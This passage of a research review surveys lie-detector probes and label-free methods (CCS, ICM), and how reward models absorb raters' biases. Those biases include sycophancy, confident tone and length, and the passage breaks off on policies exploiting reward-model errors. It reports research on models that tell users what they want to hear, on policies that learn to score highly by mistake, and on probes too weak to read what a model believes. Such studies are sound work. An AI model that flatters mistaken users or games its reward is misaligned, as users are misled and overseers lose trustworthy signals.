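More intensive character training raised their scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, was for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. It came from a different kind of finetuning, on harmful medical advice, which made the model misbehave far outside medicine. The researchers had trained a new probe on that model with ordinary facts, so this result agrees with the evidence from implanted facts that when a model moves away from the truth, a probe can follow it.

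### Eight probes on models that play a part

Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead had models produce the false answers themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The final dataset contains 8,916 answers.

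The researchers first scored each answer with the prompt that had produced it. A probe can separate true from false answers in this setup by detecting the character's prompt, which comes before all of the false answers and none of the true ones. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

Three further tests reverse the usual relation between truth and another property:

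- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong one.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt states that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)" above "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC for Llama. Eight earlier probes fill nine rows because the researchers tested one of them in two forms.

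| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
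| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

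Most of the earlier probes did well only when the two answers had different prompts. When the prompts were the same, two probes fell from about 0.9 to below chance. The probes did worse on the compliance test, where all but one usually scored the wrong answer in the right format higher. The exception ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests. These probes had learned to detect whether a model was following instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data.

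The character's-belief test comes closest to testing whether a probe reports what some person thinks. Both versions of the simple-statement probe lost accuracy on it, so attributing a belief to a named person can make a truth probe less accurate. The chat format accounts for part of the first version's loss. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a similar probe on the same Llama model worked on chat text at layer 56 but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

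The new probe was also trained on simple facts, but von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. The correct answer is then unlikely and against the instructions, but it is still labelled true. As the researchers say, this makes the probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance unsurprising. Its scores with the characters are more informative, and they were at least 0.90 on all three models. But other properties probably mislead probes too. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers had the same character prompt.

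That probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney and Africa, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney and Africa found that four lie detectors, including this probe, worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. Many earlier test models did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said, so the researchers also built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

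Using characters can't separate truth from consensus either. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, and well-informed people today accept those answers. The new probe could be tracking truth, modern consensus or what the assistant would normally say.

### The missing test with real misconceptions

I found no experiment that trained a probe on labels containing people's real misconceptions and then tested it on claims people commonly get wrong. I also found none that compared probes trained on expert and lay labels for the same claims. Marks and Tegmark deliberately avoided misleading statements like those in TruthfulQA, and the studies with characters used false beliefs only to test probes trained on correct labels.

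Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask lay people to label several thousand claims and have experts check them. They would train a probe on the lay labels, then compute its AUROC against the expert labels on new claims that most lay people get wrong. A score near 1 would mean that the probe follows the experts, and a score near 0 that it follows the lay labelers. The test claims should be ones the model answers correctly when asked directly. Otherwise, the probe might fail because the model shares the misconception. Researchers should also vary the share of misconceptions in the training set.

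Even a probe that scored 1 might be following expert opinion rather than the truth. To tell which, researchers need facts that the model can work out but experts would get wrong, and an independent way to check the answers. The simulated vault of Roger and colleagues meets these conditions, because a program's actual effect on the diamond is known even when every measurement is misleading. Questions about history or medicine can rarely be checked this way, because the answer key is itself expert opinion.

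## Methods that use no labels and what they find

A model or probe trained without labels has no labeler's mistakes to learn. Methods of this kind rely on the consistency of true statements. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and the true answers to a set of questions don't contradict one another. The methods search a model's activations or answers for something consistent in these ways, but a person's opinions usually are too, so the methods may find those opinions instead of the truth.

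### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the methods that Mallen and colleagues tried on the quirky models. Collin Burns later led OpenAI's weak-to-strong study.

CCS uses a contrast pair for each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model's activations for the two texts differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

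A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the loss includes a second term, which is small only if at least one probability is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

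The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave higher accuracy on the test set. This requires labels, but only to make that one choice.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. This is only weak evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model has been misled. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, and correctly answered examples affected the models in a similar way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

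### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Let h be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

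A probe that only counts letters can therefore have a perfect loss. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Starting from any probe, replace each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the probe's answer differs from h. The new probe answers according to h and has the same loss as the old one. (This holds for a slightly corrected loss, because the original favors low probabilities.)

The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe can't count letters unless the model's activations already contain the result in a usable form. The feature CCS finds depends on what the model represents strongly, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5.

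The first experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether a movie review was positive. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then included her opinion that the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was random, so it carried no information about the review. CCS and two simpler label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment, so the model's activations still contained that information.

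Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the answer repeated the word in Alice's opinion, so this result doesn't prove that they read a representation of her beliefs. Exactly one of the two answers repeats that word, so this feature satisfies the consistency term automatically. The prompt also gave the model good reason to expect agreement with Alice. In the version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

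A third experiment removed the repeated word. Alice sorted texts by topic and answered correctly, except that she avoided the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes on Chinchilla differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer, and the effect didn't appear in the instruction-trained T5.

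One simpler method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. In the original CCS study, it scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from comparing paired texts rather than from the consistency loss.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, works with the model's answers instead of its activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a labeled dataset D is

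U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, P is the pretrained model's probability and α is a weight. Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term subtracts points for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same math problem.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

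1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, with a preference for ones that could contradict examples already labeled. The search can also return to an earlier example.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable after reading the other labeled examples.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of the two labels and keep the one with the highest score.
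5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search.

The last step lets the search escape poor early choices. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration and a 2% chance at the thousandth. The model then trains on the final labels or uses them as examples in its prompt.

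The table compares the results for Llama 3 models with those from ordinary labels. The ordinary labels are correct for every task except the third, where each comes from a single crowdworker.

| Task | Ordinary labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
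| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used their method, ICM, to label 5,000 pairs of responses for a reward model, then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet against that reward model. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

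ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. No model could guess this preference without labels, and ICM did no better than chance.

A follow-up study, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, suggests that the tasks in the table are also fairly easy for label-free methods. Just putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and with many correctly labeled ones, presumably because the examples show the model what the task is. A simple procedure that feeds the model's answers back into its prompt and removes contradictions recovered 83% to 100%. But when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, finetuning on correct labels improved by about 10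 points, while the simple methods improved less or not at all. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM, whose label accuracy on the task of choosing the more helpful response rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%.

### Stress tests with more salient features

These tasks are favorable to label-free methods in other ways too. About half the examples are true, every question has a definite answer, and no other feature is more salient than the right one. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack these advantages and tested several kinds of method on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

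- **Bootstrapped prompting** puts the model's earlier answers in the prompt as examples and repeats. The researchers used it in place of ICM, which is much slower.
- **Label-free probes** use CCS or PCA.
- **An easy-to-hard probe** trains on correctly labeled comparisons of two numbers.
- **A hybrid probe** combines the CCS loss on the hard questions with an ordinary loss on the number comparisons.
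- **Ensembles** combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. Some use a form of majority vote, and others give more weight to probes that do well on the number comparisons.

In the first set of tests, the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong. In each pair, they made one randomly chosen solution stand out. In one version, a professor agreed with its answer. In the others, it had unusual punctuation or a different tense. The professor's agreement hurt performance the most, probably because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. A professor's agreement is also ordinarily good evidence, and a method without labels can't learn that this professor is right only half the time.

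Two other datasets contain naturally competing features. LIAR has political statements labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. Civil Comments has comments from news sites, and a comment can be toxic, sexually explicit or both. The prompt specified which feature to judge.

| Test | Result for most methods | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Math, professor agrees with one solution | Accuracy fell by over 10 points | |
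| Math, altered punctuation | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points | |
| Math, altered tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points | |
| LIAR, asked about accuracy | Answers matched political leaning better than accuracy | PCA ensembles |
| Civil Comments, asked about sexual content | Answers matched toxicity at least about as well | Bootstrapped prompting |
| Computer commands, 99% or 100% of training examples safe | AUROC of 0.75 or less | Easy-to-hard probe on the larger model, 0.87 |
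| Math mixed with political opinions | About as confident about politics as about math | None |

Even the easy-to-hard probe, whose training labels were all correct, followed political leaning on LIAR. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salience. An 8-billion-parameter model may also contain less information about whether a politician's claim is accurate than about which side would make it.

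The commands test resembles a search for rare misbehavior, in which nearly all the available examples are harmless. This imbalance should hurt CCS and PCA in particular. If every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". In the math tests, both probes did much worse after training only on correct solutions, as expected, but they did as well as usual or better after training only on incorrect ones, which the researchers found surprising.

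On the commands, the best method depended on the model. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data. The label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the project, attributes this to salient features such as length.

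The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give the opinions scores in the middle and spread the math scores widely. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(math) / Var(all scores)

with both kinds of question weighted equally. The ideal value is close to 1, and identical distributions give 0.5. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math, but none had a relative confidence of 0.6 or more. CCS mostly separated math from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal opinions correct.

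Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method performed reliably. The ensembles and the hybrid sometimes helped, but the PCA ensembles that avoided political leaning on LIAR failed on Civil Comments. They also tried the remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar pairs of activations and normalizes each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. This didn't noticeably help CCS or PCA ignore the professor. The researchers did not test ICM itself or any method that finetunes the model, so those might do better.

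### When human belief is the salient feature

Political leaning and the professor's opinion were unrelated to the right answer in these tests. People's beliefs are harder to separate from the truth because the two usually agree, and because beliefs are also consistent. A viewer who thinks the SmartVault's diamond is safe rejects the claim that it is gone. A probe for the viewer's belief and a probe for the truth can therefore both have a CCS loss of 0, even when a robber has taken the diamond behind a screen.

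ICM's preference for predictable labels might even favor what people believe over what is true. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), choosing the most coherent answers amounts to choosing those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. Because that model learned from text written by people, people's mistaken answers may have a shorter description than the true ones.

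Burns has suggested that few features resemble truth closely, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues counter that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs could pass the consistency test.

Even if the list were short, someone would have to choose from it. The hybrid and the weighted ensembles use correct labels on easy questions to make that choice. Such labels can rule out political leaning but not human belief, which ARC's first strategy also fails to rule out.

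ICM's score of 90.9% on TruthfulQA may not show that it avoids human misconceptions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule for this dataset uses the correct labels. It requires answers to the same question to receive the same label whenever their true labels match. ICM can therefore use one obviously false answer to identify several others as false, including a popular misconception.

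CCS has a different problem on TruthfulQA, where its results depend on the prompt. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests on Chinchilla, CCS and the simpler methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt warned against common myths. A method that had found the model's own knowledge should work without the warning.

The blog post task is more encouraging, because ICM was right about 80% of the time and human annotators only about 60%. This shows that a label-free method can use knowledge that people lack, rather than just reproduce a typical person's guess. However, people have no strong shared opinion about who wrote a particular blog post, so the task doesn't test what happens when people confidently believe something false.

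A developer might not notice if a label-free method learned a belief instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods can fail undetected, because they are most useful where nobody has correct labels to test them on.

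## What reward models take from their raters' mistakes

Most of the supervisors in the experiments so far were small models or rules that researchers invented, but reward models usually learn from people's choices between answers. If raters pick wrong answers because of a feature of the text, such as a confident tone, the reward model can learn to favor that feature too.

### How comparisons become scores

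Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the version used for language models. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

For each comparison, the training loss is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores and falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

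Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one, and 60% prefer the wrong one. If the wrong answer leads by g, the average loss is

0.6 × ln(1 + exp(−g)) + 0.4 × ln(1 + exp(g))

The training loss is smallest when the formula gives the 60% rate at which raters prefer the wrong answer, which happens at a reward gap of g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model therefore ranks the wrong answer higher. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this ranking but makes it more certain, because the standard error of the gap falls from about 0.20 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000.

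Random mistakes shrink the correct answer's score lead, but it keeps winning until half the votes are wrong. If 90% of raters prefer the correct answer, its score lead is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If raters also hit the wrong button one time in five, its share of the votes falls to 74% and its lead to 1.05. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random and found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. Other training objectives may tolerate noise better. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), simulated raters made errors at rates from 5% to 38%, and Bradley-Terry models beat ordinary classifiers only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

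Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, so that some answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the reward model favors agreement on average whenever the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one are above zero. The reward model can therefore favor correction even when agreeing answers win more often, because a few agreeing answers that nearly all raters reject can outweigh a mild preference for the rest. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model slightly favors correction.

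To show that a reward model has learned a mistake from its raters, a study needs the correct verdicts, the raters' verdicts and the model's scores on new pairs of answers. Showing that the raters make the mistake isn't enough, because the model may not learn it. Reward models can also make mistakes that their raters don't, and most studies lack the data to tell these apart from copied ones.

### Agreement with the user

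The best-studied bias is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24.

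But agreeing with the user is a mistake only if the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the claim than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

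| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore reasonable. The clearest exception is in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. When a user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, these voters strongly favor the more agreeable answer. The annotators in Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries to study their differing values, slightly favor the less agreeable one.

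Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that reward models can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and a reward model may learn that agreement itself is good. It would then favor agreement with mistaken users even if no rater had ever done so. Clymer and colleagues found the same kind of failure in reward models that were trained on correct answers but learned a proxy.

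Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for truthful answers with its scores for convincing false answers that agreed with the user. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explanation, the model scored the false answer higher 95% of the time. It usually scored the truthful answer higher when that answer explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

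This is fairly good evidence that people and a reward model trained partly on human judgments share a weakness, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. The crowdworkers in this test had not labeled the training data, and some of that data came from AI judgments. The researchers also ranked difficulty by how plausible Claude 2 found each misconception, so the reward model may itself have treated the hardest ones as true. They chose each false answer because a similar reward model scored it highest among 4,096 attempts, which makes the test much harder than ordinary use.

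Shapira and colleagues used less extreme answers. For each question in which a user suggested something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and missed more in assertive answers, but complicated language did not have this effect.

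Raters can also notice an error and give it little weight. When a separate group rated overall quality, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues did not train a reward model on these ratings, so the nearest evidence comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), which added a high or low confidence score to the end of the same answer. Reward models consistently favored the high-confidence version, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. This looks like the raters' bias toward confident answers, but preference data probably contains few numerical confidence scores, so the reward models may have extended the bias beyond any preference their raters expressed.

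### Length, lists and citations

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where users compare answers about scientific literature, reports a Bradley-Terry coefficient of 0.14 for length. The coefficient is 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, which compares models that search the web. Some of this preference is sensible, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

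*Search Arena* (2025) reports that its users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. SciArena's users, by contrast, preferred citations that supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers also penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. Whether raters reward irrelevant citations therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are reading.

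In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how people and reward models judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models trained on Skywork, a popular public dataset.

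In a sample of that dataset, when only one of the two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, the formula would turn these preferences into score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. The reward models' preference for lists was close to that of the people in the study. On jargon, however, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, mostly because they chose the answer with jargon more often. Averaged across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

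Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can exaggerate weak patterns in their training data. That is plausible for jargon, but the people in the study had not labeled the dataset, so some of the difference may be between them and the people who had.

A reward model that disagrees with people isn't always wrong. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, or slightly less often. The researchers then retrained them on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. This measure treats a reward model as less accurate when it rejects flattery more often than people do, even if its choices are better.

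### Errors that raters don't notice

Raters also miss errors because the work is difficult. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors reviewed code in which someone else had inserted a bug. They came from the group that supplied training data for ChatGPT, knew the programming language and spent a median of 50 minutes on a task. Language models still caught many more bugs. The contractors were sometimes unfamiliar with the code's subject, which is a likely source of systematic errors.

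In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labelers and the researchers who hired them agreed on about 73% of comparisons between summaries. On a subset of the data, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler had an independent 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every pair, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. The labelers therefore tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. They may have shared a bias, or those pairs may have been close calls.

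Neither result shows whether a reward model learns to overlook the same errors. Reward models do predict labelers imperfectly on the summary data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on this dataset matched the labelers' choices 65% of the time, while the labelers matched one another 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different subsets, and it can't show which of the reward model's disagreements with the labelers were mistakes.

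### Errors that raters didn't supply

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical comparisons and settings. They also found it in the original language models before any preference training.

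These are differences in values rather than factual mistakes, but the raters can't have caused them, because both sets of reward models learned from the same raters. Sycophancy may partly have the same origin. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open chat models at each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The study didn't measure reward models, but one built from a sycophantic language model could favor agreement whatever its raters thought.

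Language models used as judges make another kind of mistake that has little to do with human raters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) showed three open models the same pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of the pairs.

### When a reward model knows better than its raters

Reward models, like trained students, can be right where their supervisors were wrong. The evidence for this is less direct when the raters' mistakes are not random flips.

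*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked training pairs by preference strength, a measure of how clearly reward models favor the answer that the rater chose. Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest strength made a reward model worse, and reversing their labels made it better. On those pairs, the reward models seem to have been right more often than the labels. But the test set also contained preference labels, so the improvement shows only that the reversed labels fit the raters' general pattern better, including any consistent bias.

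Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this addition, the same Claude 2 reward model selected truthful answers more often. It could therefore detect some false answers that it normally scored highly, much as Burns and colleagues' students contained correct answers that they didn't give.

The code critics did better than people from the group that rated them, but the bugs were planted, so whether a bug was real didn't depend on a reviewer noticing it. On ChatGPT preferences, where even the "correct" labels were human choices, Burns and colleagues' students recovered little of the performance gap. A more direct test would train a reward model on crowdworkers' choices and measure its accuracy on new, expert-checked pairs that the crowdworkers get wrong.

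### How well reward models recognize facts

RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models can pick the one accurate answer out of four. Its factuality set has 475 prompts, and guessing would score 25%. The scores below are from 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

| Model | Type | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5 72B | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
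| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 69.9% |

A good 8-billion-parameter reward model did better than some much more capable general models, but it still preferred an inaccurate answer on about 15% of the prompts.

The benchmark's own labels can also be wrong. Malik and colleagues labeled an answer accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed on it, and checked only some examples by hand. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from the factuality set and found that about half were mislabeled. In some of the others, the label was right but most models had preferred a smoother wrong answer. The error rate for the whole set is probably much lower, because the audit chose these items for looking suspicious. *RM-Bench*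 (2024) is smaller but was checked more carefully. It inserted factual errors into correct answers and had people verify both versions, which left 183 pairs.

### Experts and AI assistance

Replacing crowdworkers with experts changes the labels, but doesn't always settle who is right. Jha studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts had judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs in the dataset. The labels record overall preferences, so differences between the groups may reflect taste as well as factual knowledge. The three language models Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts.

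The two Skywork models in the table suggest that better data can help considerably. They are the same size and share a base model, but the newer one scored 15 points higher on factuality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes its improvement to preference data that people and AI systems selected and verified together. The two datasets differ in other ways, so verification may not account for the whole gain. Some pairs were so subjective that trained annotators couldn't confidently say which answer was better.

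AI assistance can remove raters' systematic errors, but it can also introduce new ones, because raters who defer to the same assistant will share its mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine AI and human ratings gave the most accurate results, better than either kind of rating alone.

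## What happens when a policy is trained to please a fallible judge

A reward model that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can still be a poor judge to train against. The policy generates its own answers, and training favors the ones that score highest, including any that score highly by mistake.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but gets a higher score from the reward model than any correct answer. Checking the reward model on random pairs of answers will rarely reveal the problem. But if a policy writes n answers and submits the highest-scoring one, it submits such an answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.1% for one answer, 9.5% for 100 and 98% for 4,096. Sharma and colleagues picked each false answer from 4,096 in their test of Claude 2's reward model. Reinforcement learning goes further by making high-scoring answers more common until the policy writes them on the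 first attempt.

### More approval without more correct answers

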